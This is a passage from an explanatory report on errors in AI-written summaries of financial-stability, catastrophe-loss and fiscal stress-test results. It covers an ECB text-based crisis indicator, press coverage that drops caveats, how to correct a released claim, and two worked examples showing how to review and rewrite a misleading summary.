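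A SPOT value is not the probability of a crisis. The scores are codes for categories, so "medium probability" (2) does not mean twice the chance of "low probability" (1). The indicator measures what journalists wrote, so it can rise because a danger has grown or because a newspaper is covering it more.

#### Validation

SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It had a 0.75 correlation with an established index of financial market stress. Kellner and colleagues added it to a growth-at-risk model, which estimates how weak economic growth could be in the worst 10% of cases. SPOT improved the model's fit by more than 6% for the next quarter and more than 10% for the next year, which was more than the established indicators they tested did.

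Kellner and colleagues note, however, that the results depend on the worst 10% of cases, which are only about eight observations per country in 20 years of quarterly data. The sample also includes two crises that began in financial markets, which may favour indicators that respond to financial news. The results were similar when they used the worst 25% of cases, and when they left out the pandemic.

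A harder problem is that GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so the model could classify a 2007 article as a warning because of information about the 2008 crash in that data. The prompts instructed it to use only the article, but Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that prompting cannot fully rule out leakage of later information.

They tested whether knowledge of later events affected the answers by comparing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, whose training data is more recent. The two models agreed on whether an article signalled a trigger in 83.5% of cases before GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, 82.5% between the two cutoffs and 82.9% after both. If the effect had been strong, agreement would probably have changed when only one model had that knowledge. But the test is less sensitive than it looks. Most articles signal no trigger, so two models choosing articles at random, at the rates these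 two did, would agree about 70% of the time. SPOT's rise in spring 2026, during the war in the Middle East, is more convincing evidence, because neither the war nor its consequences could have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data.

The choice of model affects the level of the indicator much more than its pattern. On the same sample, GPT-4o-mini found triggers in 24.2% of articles, GPT-5-mini in 10.8% and GPT-4o in 7.8%. The indicators built with other models still rose and fell at similar times, and their correlations with the original were 0.78 to 0.88. Kellner and colleagues do not report comparing the models' results with human readers' judgements, so it is unclear which model comes closest to a specialist's choices. A central bank could reasonably watch for a sharp rise in SPOT, but it should not claim publicly that a quarter of economic news warns of a crisis.

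The ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, gave a similar warning about language models in a November 2026 speech on monetary policy communication. Bentzien (2026), in *Lane*, reports that he said they need careful validation because their results depend on the wording of questions and the training data.

### What survived in press coverage

The working paper's cover carries a notice that it "should not be reported as representing the views of the European Central Bank". But two months earlier, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* had presented SPOT in a box within the feature by Fell and colleagues, which described it as research by ECB staff. The review is one of the ECB's main publications, so readers could fairly attribute its contents to the bank, and a disclaimer on the paper does little to change that.

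The table shows whether each of six conditions appeared in two news stories. Cyprus Mail covered the working paper, and Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* covered the earlier feature.

| Condition | Working paper | Cyprus Mail | ECB review | Digital Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The views are not the ECB's | Yes | No | No | No |
| All articles come from one newspaper | Yes | No | Yes | No |
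| The model may know about later events | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Other models find far fewer triggers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reliability, interpretability and data governance remain challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI complements expert judgement and cannot replace it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each story kept only one of its source's conditions. Cyprus Mail called the study a working paper and credited its findings to "researchers", so a careful reader would not have taken SPOT for official policy. Digital Watch wrote that the ECB had introduced "its SPOT indicator". Its summary also says that AI helped the bank identify risks "more precisely", although Fell and colleagues warn that they have not shown their AI-based measure of tone to be more accurate than older methods.

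Cyprus Mail also made the findings sound stronger by reporting that SPOT "consistently increased ahead" of major episodes of stress. The paper's abstract says that SPOT rises "ahead of" such events, but the main text describes peaks "around the onset", and an appendix finds that SPOT generally moves in the same quarter as the market stress index. An indicator can start to rise before a crisis and peak when it begins, so these statements are compatible. But the timing matters to a finance ministry deciding when to build up reserves, because it may be too late by the time the indicator peaks.

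The press is only partly to blame. Neither the abstract nor the paper's non-technical summary mentions that the articles came from one newspaper, that the model might have been trained on information about later events, or that other models found fewer triggers. A reporter working only from those pages could not have included these limitations. The condition that Cyprus Mail kept appears in the paper's conclusion, which the story summarises at length. Two stories are too few to estimate how often news stories keep a paper's caveats, but they suggest putting the most important ones in the abstract.

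Attribution can weaken further when one outlet relies on another. Cyprus Mail's *ECB develops new indicators to monitor euro area bank vulnerabilities* (2026) covers a different working paper, which describes indicators built from bank stress tests and does not mention AI. The headline and first sentence credit the ECB. UA.News' *ECB creates two indicators to monitor bank vulnerabilities* repeated that attribution. Both articles mention further down that the source was a working paper, but someone who sees only the headline would take the indicators for the ECB's own.

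CNA's headline *ECB economists turn to Reddit and AI to read investors' mood* makes clear whose work it is with just one extra word, "economists". The ECB could encourage accurate headlines like this by putting "staff research" in the titles of its economists' papers, where reporters and search engines would pick it up.

### Correcting a released claim

Before correcting anything, staff need to establish that there was an error. The pool should log an error when a statement did not match the evidence available at release. Fell and colleagues point out that a financial stability report can look wrong in hindsight because a shock never came, or because the warning led people to prevent the damage. A stress test is not wrong just because its scenario did not happen.

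The table applies a five-step correction procedure to the pool's claim that €2.5 billion covered its "maximum storm loss".

| Step | What the pool does |
|---|---|
| Log the error | Records the exact wording, where it appeared, who reported it and when, and hides the dashboard tile the same day |
| Find who relied on it | Checks distribution lists, download records and later documents, and searches the web for quotations |
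| Publish a dated correction | Explains at the original address what was wrong and what has changed |
| Withdraw if needed | Marks the board paper "withdrawn", because its conclusion fails |
| Notify users | Writes to the board, reinsurers, the ministry and any journalist who quoted the claim |

A small error needs only a correction. If staff find that an error undermines a conclusion, or cannot rule this out within a few days, they should withdraw the statement until they have redone the work. In the meantime, a short notice that the figure is under review will keep more people from relying on it.

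Codes for official statistics offer a good model for the correction itself, although they do not bind a catastrophe pool. The European Statistics Code of Practice expects statisticians to correct errors as early as possible and to publicise the correction. The 2018 edition of Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics asks them to explain the scale, nature, cause and impact of an error. ENISA's log entry, "References edited", gave none of these except perhaps the nature. The pool's notice could read:

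"Correction, 12 March 2026. From 4 February to 11 March, our dashboard gave €2.4 billion as the pool's maximum storm loss. The figure is the wind loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year, so larger losses are possible. It leaves out flooding and some insured homes. A language model added the word 'maximum', and we did not check it before release. We withdraw our statement that the pool's funds cover its maximum loss."

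Publishing a notice is rarely enough. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed one clinical trial report that a journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose context they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Some databases also did not direct readers to the notice.

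People who saved a paper earlier or copied its reference from someone else's bibliography can easily miss a retraction notice. Corrections to a loss estimate can be missed in the same way, since the board may keep a printed copy and a ministry may have entered the number in its own spreadsheet. But the pool has an advantage over a journal because it knows many of its readers by name.

Direct messages should therefore reach more people than a notice on a website, though they don't guarantee action. Avenell and colleagues (2022) wrote to people whose medical reviews and guidelines had cited retracted trials. About half replied, but few had published a notice a year later. The pool should ask recipients to confirm that they have read the correction and to say whether they used the figure in a decision. If a reinsurance contract depended on the figure, someone should telephone the recipient.

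The withdrawn page should stay at its original address with the notice at the top. Deleting it would leave people who follow an old link with no explanation. The notice should appear in the page's text as well as in a coloured banner, because an AI system that retrieves the page may extract only the text.

Sometimes the institution's statement was right but someone else misreported it. The United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics entitle statistical agencies to comment on misinterpretation and misuse of their figures. An institution can likewise ask the outlet for a correction and link to the original wording. It should prioritize mistakes that could affect a decision, such as a scenario reported as a forecast.

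Finally, staff should look for the same error elsewhere. The prompt that produced "maximum" may also have generated captions for other tiles, including some that nobody has complained about. Staff can use the provenance record to find every caption from that prompt and check each against its source.

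## Worked example: a catastrophe loss summary

In this invented example, a US state runs a fund that insures homes against hurricanes. The fund's catastrophe model simulates 10,000 years and estimates the 1-in-200-year loss at $1.8 billion. An analyst asks a language model to summarise this result for a public briefing to state legislators, who will decide how much reinsurance the fund buys. The language model writes, "Losses will not exceed $1.8 billion in the next 200 years." The amount is right, but the sentence misstates what a return period means.

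### From simulated years to a loss curve

The 10,000 simulated years are alternative versions of the coming year, not a forecast of the next 10,000 years. For each one, the model draws a random set of hurricanes from its catalogue and calculates what each would cost the fund. Three of the years might look like this:

| Simulated year | Loss from each hurricane | Largest single event | Total for the year |
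|---|---|---|---|
| A | No hurricanes | $0 | $0 |
| B | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| C | $500 million, $200 million and $100 million | $500 million | $800 million |

Analysts sort the 10,000 yearly totals from largest to smallest. The return period of each total is 10,000 divided by its rank, so the 50th largest is the 1-in-200-year loss. Plotting the totals against their yearly probabilities produces the aggregate exceedance probability curve. Doing the same with the loss from each year's largest single event produces the occurrence exceedance probability curve.

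| Rank | Return period | Yearly probability | Total for the year | Largest single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | 10 years | 10% | $0.4bn | $0.3bn |
| 200th | 50 years | 2% | $0.9bn | $0.8bn |
| 100th | 100 years | 1% | $1.3bn | $1.1bn |
| 50th | 200 years | 0.5% | $1.8bn | $1.6bn |
| 10th | 1,000 years | 0.1% | $4.0bn | $3.8bn |

A reinsurance contract that pays out separately for each storm depends on the largest event, while reserves for the whole year have to cover the total. Both the $1.6 billion figure for the largest event and the $1.8 billion figure for the total can be called "the 1-in-200-year loss", so a summary that doesn't specify which one it reports could leave the fund's reserves $200 million too low.

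Return-period losses also cannot simply be added. If the state's north and south coasts each have a 1-in-200-year loss of $1 billion, the 1-in-200-year loss for the whole state is usually less than $2 billion, because the two coasts rarely have their worst years at the same time.

### The chance of a larger loss in 200 years

In any one year, there is a 99.5% chance that losses do not exceed $1.8 billion. If the years are independent and the risk stays constant, the chance that losses stay within that limit for 200 years in a row is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one year with a larger loss is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, so the AI summary rules out something that is more likely than not to happen. The chance of two or more such years is about 26%.

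The chance of a larger loss is about 5% over 10 years and passes 50% after 139 years. Legislators who wanted a figure with only a 5% chance of being exceeded in 200 years would need the 1-in-3,900-year loss. Only two of the 10,000 simulated years have totals above that level, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

The coast's climate, buildings and population will change a great deal in 200 years, so the 63% is a way to explain the yearly probability rather than a forecast.

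The model run contradicts the AI summary even without this calculation. In 49 of the simulated years, the total loss was above $1.8 billion. The largest annual loss was $12 billion, and the 50 largest averaged $3.2 billion.

### Sampling error

A second run with different random numbers would give a slightly different 1-in-200-year loss. If the model simulated endless years, its estimate would converge to an exact value. Each year in a 10,000-year run has a 0.5% chance of exceeding that value, so an average of 50 years per run would exceed it, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7. In roughly 95% of runs, between about 36 and 64 years would exceed it, which is within 1.96 standard deviations of the average.

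The 95% band for the model's exact answer therefore runs roughly from the 64th to the 36th largest yearly total. In the fund's run, these totals are $1.6 billion and $2.1 billion, with empirical return periods of about 156 years (10,000 ÷ 64) and 278 years (10,000 ÷ 36).

Simulating 40,000 years would roughly halve the width of the band, so that it covers return periods of about 175 to 233 years. The calculation assumes the model draws each year independently. Some modellers use sampling methods that spread the simulated years more evenly, which can reduce the error.

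### What the band leaves out

The band shows only how closely 10,000 simulated years reproduce the model's long-run result. If the model is wrong, simulating more years narrows the band but does not correct the error. The table lists four sources of error that the band omits.

| Source of error | Effect on the $1.8 billion |
|---|---|
| Model error | Could raise or lower it by an unknown amount |
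| Excluded perils | Flooding would raise it, but nobody has estimated by how much |
| Price rises after a disaster | About $2.07 billion, if a shortage of builders raises repair costs by 15% |
| Old exposure data | About $1.91 billion, if insured values have grown by 6% since the fund collected the data |

The last two together bring the loss to about $2.19 billion (1.8 × 1.15 × 1.06), above the top of the sampling band. The multiplication is approximate because homeowners pay a fixed deductible first, so a 15% rise in repair costs can raise the fund's losses by more than 15%. Limits on what each policy pays have the opposite effect.

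A real model update gives some idea of how much estimates can change. The modelling company Verisk revised its US hurricane model to include the 2021 and 2022 seasons and newer data on buildings. The updates raised the average yearly loss across Florida by 8.1%, according to the *Professional Team Report* (2025), an audit for the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, the state panel that reviews such models. Changes to the historical storms and the simulated catalogue alone added 7.7%, and shifted losses by up to 25% in some counties. Simulating more years with the old version would not have revealed these differences. The figures are for average losses, so the 1-in-200-year loss may have changed by more or less.

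Small changes in location data also affect losses. In the same update, losses rose in Franklin County because the central points of its ZIP codes had moved closer to the coast, and fell in neighbouring Gulf County because its points had moved inland.

### Reviewing and rewriting the summary

The summary gets full review, because an error in the briefing could leave the fund without enough money after a hurricane.

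The analyst traces each part of the sentence to its source. The $1.8 billion comes from the 50th row of the sorted yearly totals, which confirms that it is not the single-event figure. The analyst finds no source for "will not exceed" or "in the next 200 years". A catastrophe modeller who did not produce the summary then repeats the sort, counts the 49 larger years and rejects the sentence.

Software that searches for phrases such as "will not exceed", "maximum" and "worst case" could have flagged this sentence, but it would miss "the fund is safe for two centuries".

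The limitation record for the run contains the four sources of error in the table above and the data date, 31 December 2025. The analyst uses the record to write a new version, the modeller checks its exact wording, and the fund's chief actuary releases it.

| | Rejected | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | "Losses will not exceed $1.8 billion in the next 200 years." | "Each year, there is a 0.5% chance that the fund's total losses from hurricane winds exceed $1.8 billion before reinsurance. If the risk stayed the same for 200 years, the chance of at least one such year would be about 63%. Higher repair prices after a storm and growth in insured values since December 2025 could raise the $1.8 billion to about $2.2 billion. These figures leave out flooding." |
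| Chart label | "200-year maximum: $1.8bn" | "1-in-200-year wind loss, yearly total before reinsurance, without flooding: $1.8bn" |

The released briefing is much longer, but a legislator who reads only its first sentence still gets a correct statement. The sampling band of $1.6 billion to $2.1 billion goes in a technical annex because readers could easily mistake it for the full range of uncertainty.

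The fund could also make $2.2 billion its main estimate. That would be more useful for buying reinsurance, provided the modeller can defend the 15% and 6% adjustments and the briefing explains them.

### Actuarial standards on models and communication

The Actuarial Standards Board sets standards of practice for actuaries in the United States, not for institutions. If the fund's analyst is not an actuary, the standards don't directly govern the analyst's summary, but the fund could still adopt them as its own rules.

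The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) covers actuaries who select, use, review or evaluate catastrophe models. Under the standard, they should understand the model's basic components, judge whether it suits its purpose and determine that it has been appropriately validated. To check the output, they might compare it with another model's output or with past losses, or test whether it responds reasonably to changes in the inputs. Their reports should disclose the model they used, its purpose, the inputs they supplied and any adjustments to the results. If the fund published $2.2 billion, its actuary would therefore need to describe the adjustments that raised the figure from $1.8 billion.

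Actuaries may rely on experts, but they should disclose how far they do so. This reliance is often unavoidable. *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015), from Australia's professional body, the Actuaries Institute, notes that most actuaries are not experts in catastrophe modelling.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, which took effect in 2020, covers models more generally. Its definition of model risk includes misuse and misinterpretation, so it applies to errors like the rejected sentence, which misdescribed a sound model run. An actuary who communicates a model's results should understand its known weaknesses and disclose the important ones. The standard also suggests reconciling each run with earlier ones, which would help the fund explain why its loss had changed without relying on a language model's guess.

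It is less clear whether a language model that writes summaries is itself a "model" under ASOP 56. The definition is broad enough to include non-quantitative methods and qualitative output. If the standard applies, an actuary who has little insight into how the language model works should disclose how much they relied on it and try to understand its main strengths and limitations.

The actuary who sends the summary is responsible for it under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), on communication, whether or not ASOP 56 covers the tool. An actuary who relies on another source for data or other information can disclaim responsibility for it by saying so. But this exception would be a poor excuse for the rejected sentence, because the $1.8 billion from the model was correct and the error was in the conclusion.

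A communication under ASOP 41 should be clear to its intended users and identify the responsible actuary. A full report should normally also give the date of the information, any cautions about uncertainty and any limits on use of the findings. The standard covers emails, spreadsheets and websites as well as formal reports. If the same actuary later reaches a materially different result, they should make clear in the new communication that the old one is no longer valid and explain why.

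The standard also covers readers the actuary did not write for. Actuaries should recognise the risk of misquotation and take reasonable steps to present their documents clearly and fairly. They can require anyone who passes a document on to share all of it. But the standard does not require actuaries to contact anyone other than the intended users, so the fund would need its own rule to oblige its actuary to write to a journalist who had quoted the wrong sentence.

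ASOP 41 may soon change. The Actuarial Standards Board approved a third draft of a revision and accepted comments until 1 June 2026. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) announced the approval on 2 March.

### Florida's hurricane model commission

Florida's rules for hurricane models are more formal than the actuarial standards. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, an independent panel of experts, in 1995 because insurers were beginning to use computer models to justify their prices. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) explains the law and contains the current standards, which the commission revises every odd-numbered year.

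Insurers filing residential rates with the state must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, without modifying or adjusting them. This is stricter than ASOP 38, which allows adjustments if the actuary discloses them. The ban applies to rate filings, not to every use of a model. As far as feasible, the state's hurricane catastrophe fund must also calculate its premiums with methods the commission has accepted.

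Companies submit detailed documentation, and a team of specialists then audits the model on site. The Verisk audit in 2025 ran for four days in March, with a further online session in April. Under the 2023 standards, Verisk needed a documented process to keep its data and computer code consistent with its presentations and technical documents. Specialists in engineering, statistics, actuarial science, meteorology and computing also had to review the model and sign certification forms.

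During the audit, Verisk told the commission's team that it had filled in four forms using the wrong set of historical storms, and supplied corrected versions. The audit report does not link the error to AI. The team had asked for a cell-by-cell list of changes to every revised form. The hurricane fund could ask for the same when someone revises a loss summary, because a reviewer who sees only the new version may miss a figure that changed without a reason.

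In June 2025, the commission accepted a version of Moody's hurricane model only for projecting losses "for residential rate filings in Florida", until 1 November 2027. If an AI summary called the model "approved by Florida", readers might think the approval covered factories, other states or the wording of the summary itself. The fund should give the purpose and expiry date whenever it mentions such an approval.

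### AI in catastrophe analytics

The commission raised an issue about AI at a meeting in January 2025. Its audit team then told Verisk, Impact Forecasting and Florida International University, which runs a public hurricane model, to discuss the issue during their audits. These requests do not show whether or how the modellers used AI.

The hurricane standards published that November include "Artificial Intelligence Use" and "Artificial Intelligence-Based Software Engineering". The commission's *Flood Standards* (2025) also include a standard on AI use. The software standard matters because AI could introduce an error into the code that calculates damage, changing a loss estimate long before anyone writes a summary. When the commission published the hurricane standards, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in computer systems and statistics, but its audit team has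 specialists in both fields.

Detailed first-hand accounts of using language models in catastrophe modelling appear rare. Surveys of AI adoption by insurers and supervisors group catastrophe modelling with other work, and vendors have a commercial reason to present their tools favourably. The best available comparison is a test that two actuaries, Simon Hatzesberger and Iris Nonneman, ran on insurers' annual reports and described in a May bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026).

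The actuaries had five language models extract solvency ratios, discount rates and financial strength ratings from the 2025 reports of AXA, Generali and Zurich. They gave the models the same retrieved passages and compared 900 extractions with values they had found by hand. All five models extracted every solvency ratio and discount rate correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also extracted every rating correctly, but GPT-4.1 mini got only 66.7% of them right. The smaller models had the correct passages but still confused related companies, such as a holding company and its insurance subsidiaries.

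This is encouraging for copying a figure into a loss summary, especially if software enforces the format of the answer. But the test did not require models to explain what the numbers meant, so a model could get a perfect score and still write that losses "will not exceed" $1.8 billion.

### What actuarial bodies said about AI in 2026

The same bulletin contains advice from several actuaries, with a notice that the opinions are their own, not those of the Society of Actuaries. Dave Dillon, the society's president, writes that AI is "a tool, not an author of record". He recommends involving people when results are high-stakes, setting written standards for what reviewers check, and making rules on when to disclose AI use. He also argues that AI-assisted work needs stronger documentation than other work, because a confident tone can keep readers from noticing that limitations were left out.

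Another contributor, Shane Leib, proposes three zones for using AI in actuarial work. In the first, AI can freely handle low-risk tasks such as summarising meeting notes. In the second, it can help with calculation logic if a person reviews its work closely. In the third, which covers assumptions and governance decisions, it should only provide a cross-check. The hurricane fund's loss summary would belong at least in the second zone, even though "summarising" sounds low-risk. Deciding whether the fund has enough money would belong in the third.

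Leib warns that time saved in drafting can be lost to checking and defending the result. He cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now out of date and the developers were not doing actuarial work, so the 19% figure cannot predict how long a loss summary would take. But the study gives the fund a reason to time the whole task, including review, instead of asking staff whether AI feels faster.

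*It's still not magic*, Patel's report on AI in financial services, warns that having a "human in the loop" is not the same as human control. In its survey of 78 senior practitioners and observers, misleading outputs and hallucinations ranked second among the risks, after cyber threats and privacy breaches. In the foreword, Paul Sweeting, president of Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, says he expects regulation to struggle to keep pace with AI and wants professional judgement to play a central role.

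*AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), from Australia's Actuaries Institute and the UTS Human Technology Institute, recommends that whoever is accountable for deploying an AI system should not be the only judge of its risks. For example, one executive could run the system while the chief risk officer oversees it independently. The paper draws on a 2025 survey with only 27 respondents from financial services, most of them from larger organisations. Although 74% rated their risk management as effective for AI, fewer than half had assessed the risks of their internal AI use.

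According to *IAA Papers to Support Responsible AI in Actuarial Practice*, the International Actuarial Association has also published three papers on managing AI risks, including a governance framework. These publications offer guidance and opinion and do not replace the standards of practice.

The Australian paper includes a notice that AI helped with research synthesis, early drafting and editing. According to the notice, the authors made "all efforts" to ensure that suitably expert people reviewed, substantially revised and approved the contents. The notice does not list who checked which parts.

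## Worked example: a public finance stress test

A fiscal stress test estimates what a severe event would do to a government's debt and borrowing. In this invented example, a finance ministry's test for the coming year puts public debt at 101.5% of GDP. An AI summary of the test omits government-guaranteed loans and gives a figure of 97.5%. The legal threshold is 100%, so the summary and the test lead to opposite decisions.

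The International Monetary Fund (IMF) developed a tool for such tests in 2016. The IMF's *Fiscal Stress Test (FST)* explains that the tool compares a baseline with a scenario combining an economic shock and unexpected claims on the government. The tool reports the effect on solvency (whether the government can sustain its debt), liquidity (whether it has the cash to pay its bills) and the amount the government must borrow. According to the IMF's *Analyzing and Managing Fiscal Risks* (2016), governments had suffered an adverse shock averaging 6% of GDP about once every 12 years over the previous quarter-century.

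### Contingent liabilities

A contingent liability is a payment that a government owes only if a particular event happens. Suppose a state-owned railway borrows from a bank and the government guarantees the loan. If the railway stops paying, the bank calls the guarantee and the government takes over the loan, as the IMF's *Fiscal Costs of Hidden Deficits* (2016) describes.

A guarantee in a contract is an explicit liability, while an implicit liability rests only on the expectation that the government would step in, for example to rescue a large bank or a bankrupt region. Apart from economic downturns, most fiscal shocks have come from implicit liabilities, according to the IMF (2016). These liabilities are hard to record because no contract states an amount. In November 2025, the British Treasury issued guidance on managing them, one of the reforms listed in the UK government's *Government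 Response to 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report*.

Even explicit guarantees can be missing from the documents an analyst gives to a language model. Saxena (2017), in *How to Strengthen the Management of Government Guarantees*, points out that a guarantee costs the government nothing when issued, so it escapes the usual scrutiny of spending. Many governments lack a complete record of their guarantees, and the details are often scattered across several documents. Fewer than a fifth of the countries the IMF surveyed published quantified statements of their contingent liabilities.

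The figures that do exist can measure different things. Suppose the invented ministry has guaranteed loans worth 10% of GDP, which is its maximum exposure. If each loan has a 2% chance of default in a normal year and the government recovers nothing, the expected payment is 0.2% of GDP. In the ministry's stress scenario, lenders call 40% of the guarantees, which costs 4% of GDP. A summary that called any of these numbers "the cost of guarantees" could mislead a reader who needed one of the others.

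The scenario uses a much higher figure than the expected payment because borrowers tend to fail together in a crisis. Between 1990 and 2014, contingent liabilities that fell due cost governments about 6% of GDP on average and 57% in the worst case, according to the IMF research that Saxena cites.

### The debt equation

Economists project the debt ratio, which is public debt as a share of GDP, with this equation:

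next year's debt ratio = current ratio × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *g*) − *pb* + *o*

*i* is the average interest rate on the government's debt, and *g* is the growth rate of nominal GDP, meaning GDP in current prices. Interest adds to the debt, while growth lowers the debt ratio by raising GDP. The primary balance, *pb*, is revenue minus all spending except interest. It is negative when there is a deficit, so subtracting it raises the debt ratio. The last term, *o*, covers other flows that add to debt, such as payments on called guarantees. Both *pb* and *o* are shares of next year's GDP.

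In the ministry's scenario, debt starts at 90% of GDP, the interest rate is 5%, nominal growth is zero, the primary deficit is 3% of GDP and payments on guarantees are 4% of GDP.

| Step | Calculation | Debt as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Add interest | 90 × 1.05 | 94.5% |
| Adjust for growth | 94.5 ÷ 1.00 | 94.5% |
| Add the primary deficit | 94.5 + 3 | 97.5% |
| Add called guarantees | 97.5 + 4 | 101.5% |

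Some terms in the equation are easy to misread. If prices rise by 2%, zero nominal growth means real output falls by about 2%, so a summary that calls the scenario "no growth" would make a recession sound like a standstill. The interest rate is the average rate on all existing debt, which usually changes more slowly than the rate on new bonds.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. With nominal growth of 3% and everything else unchanged, debt would reach about 98.7% of GDP, below the threshold even with the guarantees. At zero growth, debt passes 100% once payments on guarantees exceed 2.5% of GDP.

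### From the summary to the minister

The invented country's law requires the finance minister to send parliament a debt reduction plan if the yearly stress test puts debt above 100% of GDP. An official gives a language model the budget table and asks for a sentence for the minister's briefing. The guarantees are in an annex that another team maintains, so the model doesn't receive them. It writes, "Under the stress scenario, debt would rise to 97.5% of GDP, remaining below the 100% threshold."

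This sentence at least describes the result as a scenario. The briefing shortens it to "Debt will peak at 97.5% of GDP, so no debt plan is needed." A press officer then prepares a line for the minister's radio interview: "Official forecasts show that debt will stay below 100% of GDP even in a crisis." These changes present a scenario as a forecast, one year's result as a peak, and a test of one crisis as a test of any crisis. Once the minister says the line on air, bond investors and members of parliament can fairly treat it as the ministry's view.

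Recalculating the figure does not catch the error. A colleague who multiplies 90 by 1.05 and adds 3 also gets 97.5, because the check uses the same incomplete inputs. Searching the ministry's full results for "97.5" does not catch it either, since the number appears there as a subtotal.

Writing out the whole debt equation and finding a source for every term, even those that should be zero, reveals the omission. A second analyst, the assurer in the Aqua Book's terms, finds sources for the debt, interest, growth and primary deficit but none for other debt-creating flows. The analyst asks the team that keeps the register of guarantees, learns that the scenario includes guarantee payments of 4% of GDP, and confirms that the primary deficit does not already count them. This confirmation is needed because some accounts record a called guarantee as ordinary spending, where adding it again would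 overstate the debt.

Comparing the summary with the final line of the ministry's own debt model would also reveal the gap. But if an AI agent had built the model from the budget table, both the summary and the model would omit the guarantees, and the comparison would miss the gap.

The ministry's chief economist releases this version:

"Public debt would rise from 90% to 101.5% of GDP next year, above the legal threshold of 100%, if nominal GDP did not grow, the average interest rate on the debt was 5%, the primary deficit was 3% of GDP and lenders called guarantees worth 4% of GDP. We have not estimated how likely this scenario is. It leaves out rescues of banks or regions that the government has not formally guaranteed."

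The conditions and the result stay in one sentence. The minister now has to prepare a debt plan, which would have seemed unnecessary from the AI summary.

### How the OBR states its assumptions

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces Britain's official fiscal forecasts, published its first fiscal stress test in its *Fiscal risks report* (2017). That test built on a scenario that the Bank of England had designed for testing banks. The test in the *Fiscal risks report* (2019) built on the IMF's scenarios for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. In each report, the OBR thanks the other institution for its help and states that the judgements are the OBR's, not the other institution's. A finance ministry could likewise state who chose the scenario and who calculated its effects.

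The 2017 report puts the chance of a recession in any five-year period at around one in two, and of a financial crisis at around one in four. These probabilities apply to recessions and financial crises in general, not to the specific scenario in the stress test. A summary that gave the test's borrowing figure a one-in-four chance would be wrong, because some crises are milder than the scenario and others are worse.

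The OBR also separates its forecast from its scenarios. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) assesses the government's targets under a central forecast, then tests that forecast's sensitivity in an alternative economic scenario.

The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects the public finances 50 years ahead under several sets of assumptions. In its baseline, debt starts to rise in 2032–33 and is clearly on an unsustainable path by the late 2040s. The OBR gives enough alternatives for readers to see how much the path depends on its choices:

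- If total factor productivity (output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain) grew 0.3 percentage points faster each year, debt in 2075–76 would be about 120% of GDP lower.
- A major economic shock every nine years would add about 50% of GDP to debt by then, compared with a scenario that has the same weaker starting position and no shocks.
- The baseline assumes that income tax thresholds rise with earnings, although the legal default is for them to rise with inflation. Following the legal default would raise revenue excluding interest from 41% to 47% of GDP by 2075–76, before any effects on the economy.

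The last assumption is a good example of honest disclosure because the OBR states where its definition of unchanged policy differs from the law and by how much. A summary containing only "on current policies, debt becomes unsustainable" would hide that choice.

The OBR also says the scenarios should "not be seen as forecasts", because future governments would almost certainly raise taxes or cut spending before debt reached such levels. Unlike the storm in a hurricane model, a debt scenario can be prevented by the government that reads it.

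### Scenarios reported as forecasts

The OBR repeated the warning on a slide in *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026), which describes the projections as "Not forecasts – illustrations of scale of pressures". Press coverage kept part of this warning. AJ Bell's *UK debt will grow "explosively" if not addressed by governments* includes a condition in its headline and mentions further down that the scenarios are not forecasts. But it introduces the OBR as "the UK's official forecaster" and says that it "predicted" pressure on spending. Readers who know an institution for its forecasts will naturally take its other numbers for forecasts too.

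The Week's coverage of the 2017 stress test, *OBR calls for continued austerity as UK fails 'stress test'*, departed further from the source by presenting analysis as advice. The OBR's *Overview of the fiscal risks report* states that "None of this should be taken as a recommendation" on particular taxes, spending or risks. Its *July 2017 fiscal risks report presentation slides* instead mention 57 issues that the government "might wish to consider".

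Press reports of the main figure also differed. City AM's *Budget watchdogs warn another financial crisis would destroy government deficit plans* reported that the deficit would be £158.5 billion higher by 2021–22 than in the March forecast, while The Week wrote that the government would have to borrow £158 billion more by 2020–21. One of them probably has the wrong year, and The Week's wording could also mean a total over several years rather than one year's deficit.

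Journalists made these changes years before they could have used a language model, so the news articles used to train AI systems include many scenarios presented as predictions. A phrase search like the one suggested for the hurricane summary could therefore include "will", "forecast", "predict" and "expect".

### Stress scenarios written by language models

An institution could also ask a language model to invent the scenario. Soleimani (2025) tested this for the G7 economies in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*. Soleimani first published the paper in December 2025 with results from GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and has since revised it with new runs from August 2026 using GPT-5.6-luna and the same Llama model.

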